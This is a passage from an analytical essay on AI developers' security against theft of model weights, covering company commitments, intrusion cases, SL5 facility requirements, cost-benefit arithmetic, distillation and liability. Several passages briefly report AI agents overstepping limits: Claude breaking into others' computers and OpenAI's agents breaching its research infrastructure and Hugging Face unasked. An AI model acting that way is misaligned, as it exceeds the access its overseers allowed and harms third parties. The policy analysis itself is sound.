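| Second quarter | $11.56 billion | 145% | $974 million profit |
| Third quarter | $16.96 billion | 47% | $567 million loss |

Anthropic's revenue kept growing, but the increase fell from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. The incidents may not explain the slowdown, because several other things happened at the same time. Mowshowitz points to customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's models, a problem with how long one of them retained data, a strong new model from OpenAI and a possible seasonal lull. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the operating loss to the cost of renting extra computing power.

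The customer figures look even better but are even less useful for judging whether customers punish a breach. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that the number of customers paying at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from more than 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later. Net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what the same customers spent a year before, was about 900%. Both figures compare one September with the next, so they would barely change if a few hundred customers had left in August. Any who left would have been reacting to Claude breaking into someone else's computers, which doesn't show how customers would react if a foreign government had its own copy of Claude.

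## How far do developers fall short of security against states?

Investors and customers can't punish weak security that they can't see, and outsiders can't directly observe how well a frontier developer protects its weights. They have to infer it from the protection the developer has achieved, the promises it has made, the money it spends or the tests it has failed, and each of these can mislead.

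The most useful evidence would show which of RAND's classes of attacker a developer would stop today. That is hard to establish, because a security level is a prediction about attacks that mostly haven't happened, and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Promises are easier to collect, because the large developers publish their safety policies. But a company can break a promise, or do better than it promised and keep the details secret so that they don't help thieves.

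A budget doesn't show how well a company spends it. The American banks Anderson describes spent less on security than European ones and suffered less fraud. A budget also leaves out the research a company loses by restricting its staff, which Brundage considers a larger loss than the money spent. Failed security tests are the strongest evidence, because somebody got in. But each one shows only that one route was open at one time, and the public hears only about the tests that someone chose to publicize.

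Even a perfect measure of protection wouldn't show which developers underinvest. Suppose developer A has weaker security than developer B, but A's model is barely better than ones that anyone can download. The next improvement would cost A $3 billion and prevent $1 billion of expected harm. B's model is more dangerous, and its next improvement would cost $500 million and prevent $2 billion of expected harm. Only B is underinvesting, even though A's security is weaker.

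### What have the companies promised?

The table covers commitments that five developers published in 2025 and early 2026.

| Developer | Document | Attackers it covers | Attackers it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report, February 2026 | Most attackers, for models under its ASL-3 protections | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic; sophisticated insiders |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | From SL2-type to SL4-type attackers, depending on what the model can do | At SL2, organized criminals and states; at SL4, the top-priority operations of the most capable states |
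| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Names none | Names none |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | Hackers and thieves in general | Names none, but limits protection of the riskiest models to what is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Risk Management Framework, 2025 | A motivated attacker that isn't a state | States, by implication |

Anthropic and xAI gave the clearest answers, and neither claimed it could stop a determined state. Meta's qualification, "commercially practicable", comes close to describing the private optimum, because what is commercially practicable for Meta depends on its own costs and gains.

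Google DeepMind tied its security levels to RAND's scale. According to AI Lab Watch, it recommended SL4 for models that had basically taken humans out of AI research and SL3 for models slightly short of that. The level below was SL2, the recommendation Nevo objected to. AI Lab Watch also complained that Google DeepMind called all of these levels recommendations and gave outsiders no way to check them. Google revised the framework in September 2025 but kept the link to RAND's levels.

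OpenAI defined a "High" security standard in 2025 and left a stricter "Critical" one for later. AI Lab Watch found the High standard too vague to tell whether OpenAI was meeting it. That criticism may no longer apply, because Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that OpenAI began strengthening its safety requirements after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

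Anthropic has replaced the policy that AI Lab Watch criticized. In the old policy, Anthropic promised a future standard for protecting model weights against states but did not specify what it would be. Under version 3, in effect since February 2026, Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months.

In the first of these reports, Anthropic judged the risk in four areas to be low or very low: sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Anthropic also admits that it can't yet stop a determined state. These positions are consistent if it thinks that a state is unlikely to steal Claude, or that a theft would add little to those four risks. But a state could also use a stolen model for ordinary espionage or military planning, which the four areas don't cover.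 Anthropic's work could therefore pass a cost-benefit test that leaves out much of *E*, the loss to everyone else.

Protection also varies by model. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had ASL-3 protections, including controls against theft of its weights, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 had less extensive ones. This makes sense if the older model would be less useful to a thief.

### Enough for today, too late for tomorrow

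A developer can have adequate security now and still be falling behind. AI Lab Watch wrote that strong security wasn't yet necessary, but that a company couldn't simply switch to SL5 when it needed to. Based on conversations with security specialists, it thought that reaching SL5 in less than about two years would probably be prohibitively expensive.

It therefore recommended that developers prepare in advance so that they could adopt SL5 when they needed it. Suppose a company expects to train a model in January 2029 that could do most AI research by itself, and the preparations take two years. It has to start by January 2027, when its models may not yet justify the expense. If it waits until the danger is clear, it will be two years late, even if its security was appropriate for every earlier model.

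The option costs money and may prove useless if models improve more slowly than expected. AI Lab Watch also expected AI to make some security work much cheaper, which is a reason to postpone that work and start with what AI can't speed up, such as constructing buildings.

### Who has rated them, and on what basis?

AI Lab Watch thought that OpenAI's High standard sounded like SL2 or slightly better, but it was judging the published standard, and OpenAI's real defences may be stronger or weaker. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gave its fictional leading American developer SL2 security. They based this on what they thought a fast-growing technology company would have, without inspecting one for the purpose.

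Joshua Saxe of the firm Abundant Security, who reviewed an account of a break-in at OpenAI, told Frenkel and colleagues that the company's security was about what he would expect from a research lab that had grown very fast. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed a break-in at Anthropic for The Washington Post and thought Anthropic could have done much better, as Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports. Both men had seen technical findings, so their opinions are more informative than a reading of policy documents. But the findings concerned business software and code, and neither man quantified how well the companies guard their model weights.

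Anthropic's statement of which attackers it can stop is probably the best available estimate of any developer's security. The company in effect claims roughly SL3 against outsiders and somewhat less against insiders, and it does not claim SL4. Companies have little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses, although warning about them can protect a company from later lawsuits and support a request for government help.

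Anthropic and xAI have more or less said that they fall short of SL4, so the case that they do is fairly strong. For OpenAI, Google and Meta, the shortfall is only an inference. Google's security may be better than its published recommendations suggest, since it has defended its data centers against state hackers for many years.

### Four cases, and what was taken

In publicly known cases since 2022, two insiders, two groups of outside researchers and one hacker have reached confidential material at frontier developers, or allegedly tried to. The hacker read OpenAI's internal forum in 2023. The Indian Express reports that the hacker took details of GPT-4, while OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

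| Case | What the intruder reached | Model weights | Role of a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer, 2022–23 | Over 2,000 pages on AI chips and the systems that connect them | Not among the stolen secrets that prosecutors listed | Not proven, with an appeal pending |
| Hacktron AI at OpenAI, July 2026 | Employees' ChatGPT accounts and private code | Not taken; OpenAI says the main code repository doesn't hold them | None |
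| Hidden recorder at OpenAI, September 2026 | Allegedly, talk in an executive conference room | No sign that the recorder's owner sought them | Contact with a Saudi royal, but no proof of a government role |
| Cathedral Systems at Anthropic, reported October 2026 | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages | Not reached, according to Anthropic | None |

The Google case lasted longest. According to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding copied confidential files to a personal account for about a year from May 2022. Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. The files described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* adds that while Ding was pitching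 the new company in China, an intern used Ding's badge so that Ding would appear to be in the office.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. The judge found too little evidence of this and threw out the espionage counts in August, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. The US government is appealing the dismissal. It also imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies in October, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

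For now, the case establishes that Ding stole trade secrets, but not that he stole them for China. He had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach an international level in computing power. A state that runs such programmes can benefit from a theft without ordering it, and people outside Google lose just as much either way.

Ding's sentence also shows how hard it is to put a price on stolen methods. The judge said the standard range for him was zero to six months, which didn't reflect the seriousness of the theft. Federal sentences for theft normally rise with the size of the loss, so a range that low suggests the court attributed little measurable loss to the theft. Google still had its designs, and Ding's company hadn't built the promised supercomputer.

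### A recorder behind the television

Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025 on $385,000 a year with $2.2 million in shares. They allege that he plugged a recorder into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room around 28 September 2026. Executives met government officials in that room at about the same time, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

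OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September, and on 5 October they found a second in a bag Alfozan had left unattended. Federal agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, three days before a planned one-way flight to Riyadh. Prosecutors also describe messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family urged Alfozan to join a new AI venture there, and Alfozan agreed to go, but only after the OpenAI shares vested.

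Nobody has proved these allegations in court. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* points out that the authorities haven't established that any recording reached a foreign government, or that the Saudi government took part.

If the allegations are true, the case shows both a strength and a weakness in OpenAI's security. Its staff found the recorder within days, but Alfozan had also used an internal AI tool to look up where executives met and which of them would meet Saudi ministers, and had repeatedly gone near a room without permission to enter it. A better-trained agent might have left fewer traces, and outsiders don't know how many such devices a developer misses.

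### What does a break-in cost now?

Hacktron AI, a small security firm, got into OpenAI's systems in July 2026 with three researchers and the help of a competitor's model. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* describes the steps:

1. On 23 July the researchers found a flaw in how Discourse, the outside service that runs OpenAI's public forum, handled certain image files.
2. They asked a version of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic offers to approved security specialists, to write code that exploited the flaw. The code didn't work.
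3. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day Claude had found a way in.
4. On the forum's server the researchers found login tokens, which let a user into a service without typing a password. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees.
5. Through an employee's ChatGPT account they could read files in OpenAI's main code repository and suggest changes to them.

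They suggested one harmless change to prove they had been there, then stopped. OpenAI later found "limited reads" of private code changes and of information about its repositories. People familiar with the repository told The Wall Street Journal (republished by Mint) that it holds many of OpenAI's algorithmic secrets. OpenAI says it keeps the critical details of its models elsewhere.

The operation took less than 72 hours and less than $3,000 of AI use, according to Infobae. RAND's description of an SL2 attacker allows for $10,000 and several weeks. This suggests that RAND's 2024 cost figures are out of date, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI's weights had less than SL2 protection, because the researchers never went after them. Saxe said that until last year only a few thousand people were expert at finding such flaws. For as little as $800, criminals can now buy illicit access to the kind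 of account that Hacktron used.

A developer can fall on RAND's scale without changing anything. The size and complexity of OpenAI's code repository may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can search it quickly. The same agents also help defenders. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that one of the company's tools found 13 security problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes, and that dealing with them took another hour.

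In July, OpenAI's own agents had also got through its research infrastructure without being asked. Help Net Security reports that they combined previously unknown flaws with login details that had leaked online. A state could find both. Unknown flaws are hard to guard against, but changing a leaked password costs almost nothing.

### The office and the vault

Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, got into Anthropic through the business software that thousands of ordinary companies use for sales and staff records. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, its human researchers tried for a few days without success, and its AI agents then succeeded in less than 12 hours.

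Anthropic says Cathedral reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but no source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. It also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum.

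Anthropic and Cathedral both have reasons to slant their accounts. The news came out on the day Anthropic filed to sell shares, and Cathedral sells security services to companies and the government. A week later, OpenAI announced in *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI* that it would have Cathedral's researchers test its defences.

The recent intrusions at AI developers didn't test the security around their models. Infobae distinguishes the part of a developer that builds models, under tight security, from the part that pays salaries and sells licences using ordinary business tools. It concludes that the defences around the models kept the intruders out, which goes too far. Hacktron stopped on purpose when it saw that it could read sensitive data, and a recorder in a conference room could not have copied a model.

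Access to a developer's office systems can also help an attacker reach the weights. A foreign service can use salary records and job offers to identify employees who might be open to an approach, and meeting transcripts may show who works on what. The intrusions give little information about attacks that target the weights directly, but more about theft of algorithmic secrets, which tend to be kept in the places the intruders reached.

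### Has a state already stolen a model?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights, but weights have leaked in other ways. Meta's first LLaMA model appeared on a public message board in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a version of an older Mistral model. Both leaks became public because the leakers posted the files for anyone to download, which an intelligence service wouldn't do.

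The lack of reported thefts is reassuring only to the extent that a theft would be likely to become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model. If such a theft had an 80% chance of becoming public by now, the lack of reports should lower that estimate to about 17%. If it had only a 20% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 44%.

The second case seems more realistic for a state that uses the model quietly. The 50% is only a starting assumption. Someone who started out thinking a theft very unlikely has no reason to change their mind either.

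### A quarter of the engineers

No frontier developer has published a complete security budget. The best available figures are for staff the companies hurriedly moved to security work.

After the Hugging Face attack and Hacktron's break-in, OpenAI told a quarter of its production engineers to drop their projects and work on defence. Brockman said they "found a number of serious issues" and fixed them. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems, reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security.

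At $500,000 a year each, as in the earlier example, 150 engineers cost $75 million a year. Anthropic took in that much in about ten hours at its third-quarter rate. But the wages understate what Anthropic gave up, because the engineers would otherwise have been building products. Anthropic also delayed training a new model by a month to protect its weights. That delay may have cost far more, and the accounts might not count it as security spending.

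OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many production engineers it has, so a quarter of them could be a hundred people or several hundred. The move may also have been temporary, since OpenAI calls its next round of work a "sprint". Defending against a state that can wait for years depends on how many people stay after the sprint ends.

Brockman's remark is still some of the best evidence that a developer had been spending too little. If a few weeks of extra work turned up several serious problems, earlier work of the same kind would probably have been worth its cost. The market-failure case depends on more spending reducing risk, and the remark is directly relevant to that condition, for which most evidence is thin. Its relevance to state attackers is less clear, because OpenAI didn't say whether an intruder could have used any of the problems to reach the weights.

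It also isn't obvious that an externality was to blame. OpenAI's managers changed course after they learned how easily someone could get in, as a firm would if it had underestimated its own risk. But officials were also scrutinizing OpenAI, which gave it a reason to show that it cared about other people's losses. Both explanations are probably partly true.

A budget from 2024 would also be hard to compare with one from 2026. OpenAI now uses AI to sort almost all of its initial security alerts before a person sees them, and to search its systems for routes an attacker might take. If this works, the same money now buys more protection, so security could improve even if the budget fell.

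### Nine questions from the Senate

In April 2026, Republican senators Jim Banks of Indiana and Chuck Grassley of Iowa wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, seeking some of the missing facts. They asked for answers by 26 May. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026) reproduces the letter.

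In their plainest and most useful questions, the senators asked whether each company believes it can "robustly secure" its weights against Chinese attackers, and what it would need if it can't. They also asked how many people have privileged access to the weights, directly or indirectly, and how that number has changed. If all nine companies answered, that would settle part of the argument between Habryka and Karnofsky about how many insiders there are, including at the cloud providers.

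The senators also asked how many Chinese nationals each company employs and which jobs it closes to them. They would learn less about security from the answers than they may expect. As the letter explains, the Chinese state can put pressure on people through their family in China. But the engineer whom prosecutors accuse of planting the recorder is Saudi, and a spy service can recruit citizens of any country. A developer that shut out Chinese researchers would also lose talent, some of it to China.

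The senators also asked whether the companies would tell the government about a suspected theft, and what help they wanted from the government. Representative Ro Khanna sent his own letters in September. No public answers to either set of letters are known. The companies have good reason to keep some answers private, since a foreign intelligence service would also want to know how many people have access to the model weights.

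Banks and Grassley asked nine questions, none of them about what a company spends. Full and honest answers would show how far the companies' protection falls short, but not whether they spend too little.

### What would measure the spending gap?

To judge from a developer's protection whether it spends too little, someone would have to know what the next improvement costs and how much it reduces the chance of theft. Repeated tests could measure that reduction. Suppose a developer hires outside teams to make 20 attempts to copy a decoy file stored the same way as its weights, with a budget of up to $1 million per attempt, and six succeed. The developer then spends $600 million a year on tighter controls and repeats the test, and two succeed.

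The chance that an attempt succeeds has fallen from 30% to 10%. If a real thief of that kind tries once every five years, the annual chance of a theft falls from 6% to 2%. With $10 billion of its own at stake, as in the earlier example, the developer saves an expected $400 million a year, which is less than it spends. If others would lose another $90 billion, the expected saving for everyone, including the developer, is $4 billion a year. A developer that cares only about its own losses would drop the programme after the trial, and the $600 million would be a measured part of its underinvestment.

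Missing data weaken this exercise in three ways. Twenty attempts are too few, since luck alone could easily produce six successes in one round and two in the next. Hired testers don't bribe employees or intercept hardware in the post, so their results would be better evidence about criminals than about states. The rate of one attempt in five years is invented, but developers could estimate it better if they pooled their records of attempted intrusions, including failed ones.

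The cost side needs records that companies probably already have:

- spending on security by purpose over several years, with the length of any delay to research or releases;
- the measures that managers considered and refused, with the price and the reason;
- the measures that the company would adopt if all its rivals did the same.

AI Lab Watch asked developers to publish something like the last of these. It would separate the effect of competition from the effect of losses that fall on outsiders, because competition can't explain why a company would still refuse a measure its rivals had adopted.

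An auditor could collect all this in confidence and publish only the totals. The auditor would still need someone other than the developer to estimate how much a theft would harm people outside the company, because a developer has no commercial reason to find out.

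## Would more private spending stop a state, and be worth its cost?

The Gordon–Loeb examples assumed that every extra dollar buys a little more protection, which may not be true against a state's top-priority operation. Suppose a foreign intelligence service can reach a model through the network, an employee or tampered hardware, and uses the easiest route. Closing two of the routes stops lesser attackers who can't use the third, but barely slows the service. Most of the protection against the service comes from closing the last route, so a developer that pays to close only some of them gets little protection from the state.

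### What SL5 would require

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes much of what the whole job would involve. It is a first draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that Thiergart co-leads. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare.

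The buildings would follow the rules for rooms where American officials handle their most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling would form an unbroken shell that blocks sound and radio signals, with windows only where safety codes require them. People would enter through mantraps, pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following an authorized person in. No one could bring in phones, cameras or microphones. The racks that run protected models would have their own shielding, because a spy can extract information from the faint signals that computers give off.

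Inside, the machines with direct access to the weights sit in a separate enclave. Nothing connects to the internet, and hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave. At a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, copying out a 2-terabyte model would take 200 days, but researchers could still receive more than a billion words of text daily.

AI chips would have to block the host computer from accessing their memory, encrypt what they send to each other and resist tampering. Chip makers must build in these features before a design goes to the factory, so a developer that asks too late can't buy them at any price. Current chips don't fully meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, depends on a separate processor for some of its isolation.

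The draft sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the government's questionnaire for security clearances, and staff in the top two levels are also interviewed, as are their references. Only people at the top level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and even they may not enter alone.

Besides the cost of construction, this design would lose the developer revenue. A network with no outside connections can support training, research and internal use, but it can't serve paying customers online. Thiergart and colleagues expect more of frontier models' value to come from research inside the company. Until that happens, a developer would have to keep its best model off the market or run a less protected copy for customers, which a thief would prefer to target.

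### A $30 billion facility

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and thinks a highly secure AI data center is unlikely without government support. Suppose a $30 billion facility would cut the chance of a theft over its lifetime from 20% to 5%, and a half-finished one would not reduce it at all. Cutting the chance by 15 percentage points saves, on average, 15% of the cost of a theft, so the facility pays for itself only if a theft would cost more than $200 billion.

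A developer that would lose $10 billion saves only $1.5 billion by building the $30 billion facility, so it won't build it. If the total loss, including the developer's, is $100 billion, the facility saves $15 billion, which is half its price, so society shouldn't want it either. If the total loss is $1 trillion, the facility saves $150 billion and society should want it very much, but the developer still saves only $1.5 billion. Whether the developer is underinvesting by not building therefore depends on how much outsiders would lose.

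Small changes to the example move the break-even point a long way. In the last two rows of the table below, a state tries to steal from three developers with interchangeable models. Each developer starts with a 20% risk of theft, and only the first theft does any harm.

| Situation | Fall in the chance of a theft | Total loss needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, no cheaper alternative | 15 points | $200 billion |
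| The facility works less well and leaves a 15% risk | 5 points | $600 billion |
| Ordinary controls costing $1 billion already cut the risk to 12% | 7 points for the remaining $29 billion | $414 billion |
| One of the three developers uses the facility | 10 points | $313 billion |
| All three developers share it | 35 points | $87 billion |

The third row is the most relevant to the charge that companies spend too little. With a total loss of $100 billion, the ordinary controls cost $1 billion and save $8 billion, so society should want them. The developer refuses them because it would save only $800 million. It underinvests by $1 billion rather than $30 billion, because it is right to reject the facility.

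The last row favours a shared site, although one large enough for three developers would probably cost more than $30 billion.

Nevo doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of a data center, which a developer has to build or rent anyway. If an ordinary site would cost $25 billion and a secure one $30 billion, security costs $5 billion and breaks even at a loss of about $33 billion. The extra cost also depends on when security is added. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the American think tank IAPS, argues that building it in from the outset is simpler, cheaper and sometimes the only way. Every ordinary data center that a developer finishes now therefore makes SL5 more expensive later.

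The investment may also be divisible. Nevo would begin with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. In an emergency, these sites could also protect a model that turns out to be dangerous. RAND's design for such sites relies on strict partitions and on links that can physically carry data in only one direction. Such a site protects a model only after its months of training are over.

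### Paying for the option

Both Nevo and the Task Force want to prepare for SL5 without committing to it. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the potential losses from a theft will grow to $1 trillion, and that otherwise they stay at $100 billion. Building the facility now costs $30 billion and prevents an expected $49 billion in losses. Spending $3 billion now on designs, chip features and vetting, and the other $27 billion only if the potential losses grow, costs an expected $10 billion and prevents about $38 billion in losses. Preparing and waiting is about $9 billion better than building now, as long as the facility is ready before the thief can carry out the theft.

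A developer that bore a tenth of these losses wouldn't pay even the $3 billion. In the worse case, finishing the facility would cost it $27 billion and save it only $15 billion, so it would have no reason to use the option that the $3 billion buys.

Developers have contributed to the preparation. Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, though being thanked doesn't mean endorsing the draft. Lending experts to a working group costs much less than ordering special chips or building facilities.

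### What money can't buy

Some of what SL5 needs isn't for sale to a private company:

- **Intelligence about attackers.** Security agencies know how foreign services break in, but according to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, they seldom tell private firms. Nevo wants faster clearances for key industry staff so that officials can share classified warnings.
- **Government vetting.** A company can check only the records that the law opens to it. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private checks can ever be good enough for SL5, and Hendrycks and colleagues add that firms hold back from rigorous checks for fear of breaking discrimination law.
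- **Restricted technology.** The NSA certifies a grade of network encryption equipment for the government and its contractors that is stronger than the commercial standard in the draft. The government has also kept some anti-tamper technology to itself.
- **Realistic tests.** Nevo proposes quarterly attacks on important AI systems by the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. Commercial testers can't replicate the more advanced state techniques.

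These gaps support a rival diagnosis, that developers are exposed because the government hasn't done its part rather than because they spend too little. Defence against foreign states is a public good, and people don't expect any industry to supply it alone. They don't expect an electricity company to buy missiles to shoot down bombers, for example. This diagnosis also changes the remedy. Making a developer pay for the harm from a theft gives it a reason to buy protection, but it can't buy a classified warning. If that is the protection it lacks, the company loses money without becoming safer.

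The market-failure diagnosis fits some kinds of protection better than others. Once an agency knows which tools a foreign intelligence service uses, it can warn one more developer at almost no cost. Sanctions and prosecutions that discourage spying help every potential victim, including those that contributed nothing. But a mantrap entrance protects only one building, and the building's owner can buy it. A developer worth a trillion dollars would have a weak case for asking taxpayers to fund one.

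Both diagnoses can also be true. A developer could be at fault for neglecting cheap access controls while the government withholds the warnings that would make expensive controls worth buying. Good intelligence makes private spending more effective because a developer that knows which route a state prefers can close that one first.

So far the American government has supplied this public good only in part. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) found that data centers lacked the critical infrastructure designation that triggers federal coordination and security standards, and that no agency was responsible for leading the response to an attack on them. The think tank's main concern is keeping data centers running, but the same designation could give developers an agency to turn to about theft. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* goes further, proposing a federal partnership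 with industry to radically improve AI security.

### Can anyone keep a superpower out?

Hendrycks and colleagues call security against superpowers "implausible". They think closing every route to espionage could take years of extreme effort and would damage the companies it was meant to protect. By their account, Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and many other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance. Forcing these people out would send their talent abroad, and the companies would have to move everyone else to an isolated site. Security this tight might also alarm a rival government enough to provoke sabotage.

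They would settle for security against well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders. They worry more about dangerous weights leaking onto the internet, where terrorists could use them, than about a superpower stealing them. They also suggest that companies publicly claim to have hidden backdoors in their weights, whether or not they have. That would cost almost nothing and make a stolen model less useful to an army that couldn't trust it.

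(Their paper also contains a much larger figure, several hundred billion dollars for putting data centers deep underground. That would be the price of protection from missiles, so it doesn't belong in a debate about theft.)

Brundage reaches a more hopeful conclusion by focusing only on protecting the model weights. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up a few terabytes, and hardly anyone needs direct access to the file. A data center can therefore let questions and answers through on monitored cables with limited bandwidth, require several people to approve any transfer of the weights, and post guards around the chips. Brundage observes that most damaging attacks exploit software or trick people, and wants the weights to be as hard to reach as a safe in a deep vault. The protection doesn't have to be perfect, as long as stealing a model costs much more than training one.

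His precedents are nuclear weapons and the master keys that underpin secure websites. Organizations have kept both safe for decades while keeping them usable when needed. The keys are the weaker comparison, because their owners rarely use them, while a frontier model may answer millions of questions a day. The nuclear record is also mixed, since Soviet spies at Los Alamos stole the design of the American bomb, although nobody has stolen a bomb itself.

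That history suggests why the two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss keeping secret everything a superpower might want, including research ideas, and Brundage agrees that protecting most of those ideas would cost too much. They disagree only about weights, and Brundage has the better argument there. The objection about foreign researchers is much weaker if they can do their work without being able to copy the weights.

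Some research would still be lost, though. The SL5 draft puts every desk with access to the protected network inside a shielded room and requires a constant escort there for anyone below the top level of vetting. That may be acceptable for a few dozen engineers who look after the weights, but hardly for a thousand researchers. The draft allows lighter building rules for a company that wants to protect only weights and encryption keys, which is closer to Brundage's vision. Nobody has yet run a frontier developer under either version, so any estimates of the remaining theft risk and the lost research are guesses.

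### Would the rival get the capability anyway?

Stealing a model does less harm if the rival would soon have had a similar one anyway, for example through distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI called distillation the core of Chinese companies' AI development strategy. They named six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, that had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies concluded that distillation significantly shortens development and lowers its cost, but their summary gives no figure for either.

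The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Epoch AI dates that model's release to 29 September 2025. This apparent carelessness doesn't undo the general finding, but it is a reason not to rely on the details. Brundage also thought in 2025 that people sometimes overstated what distillation achieves, since DeepSeek's R1 still trailed OpenAI's best models on various tests.

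Protecting the weights from theft doesn't stop distillation, but the agencies recommend cheaper defences that might help: watching for accounts with suspicious patterns of use, subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, and sharing information across companies. A developer with another $100 million to spend might well do more good by spending it on these defences than on securing the data center.

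Algorithmic secrets are a second substitute. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's worth of unpublished methods would need about a third as many chips to get the same result, which matters to a country that has trouble buying chips.

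A state that can't steal the weights may therefore target the people who make them. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. The highest level of protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe adds separate sealed sites, a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and even on-site living quarters to the measures that protect the weights. The experts they consulted largely agreed that strong security was needed and that it came at a heavy cost, but disagreed about whether it was worth it. If a developer leaves its methods exposed, the $30 billion facility delays a capable rival but doesn't stop it.

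The third substitute is a model with downloadable weights, which is free. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best of these models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. The gap on Epoch's index was about 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

If a stolen model puts a rival only four months ahead of what it could have downloaded, all the harm from that lead has to occur within those four months. The theft would have to cause $50 billion of harm a month to reach the $200 billion break-even point.

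Open models may be more than four months behind. The AI newsletter Interconnects puts the gap on Epoch's index at roughly three to seven months since R1, but warns that such tests run every model in a simple standard setup instead of with the tools it was trained to use. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, though faulty hosting of the open models may account for part of the difference. The gap is also wider in cyber capabilities, which matter most to a hacking unit. The best open model was six to seven months behind in these by October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If the gap is eight months, the break-even harm falls to $25 billion a month.

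The substitutes also depend on one another. Moonshot and Z.ai, two of the companies accused of distillation, make some of the strongest open models. If American developers stopped distillation, open models would probably fall further behind, and stealing the weights would become more valuable.

None of the substitutes works well for a model that its developer keeps to itself. Outsiders can't distill a model they can't query, and Epoch's comparison leaves such models out. Stealing the weights is a state's most direct way to get one, and if the model can do AI research, a few months' use could be worth far more than the same months with a better chatbot. A developer that isn't selling the model online also loses no sales by cutting it off from the internet. The case for SL5 is therefore strongest for a powerful unreleased model, where outsiders may also have the most at stake.

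## Could liability and insurance correct the incentives?

If a developer had to pay for the harm a thief does with its model, it would bear outsiders' losses as well as its own. It would then be in the developer's interest to choose the socially optimal level of security, and nobody would have to tell it which protections to buy. For this to work, victims have to learn of the theft, win in court and collect the money.

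### Careless, or just unlucky?

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for harm only if it was careless, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil cites blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as activities already subject to strict liability.

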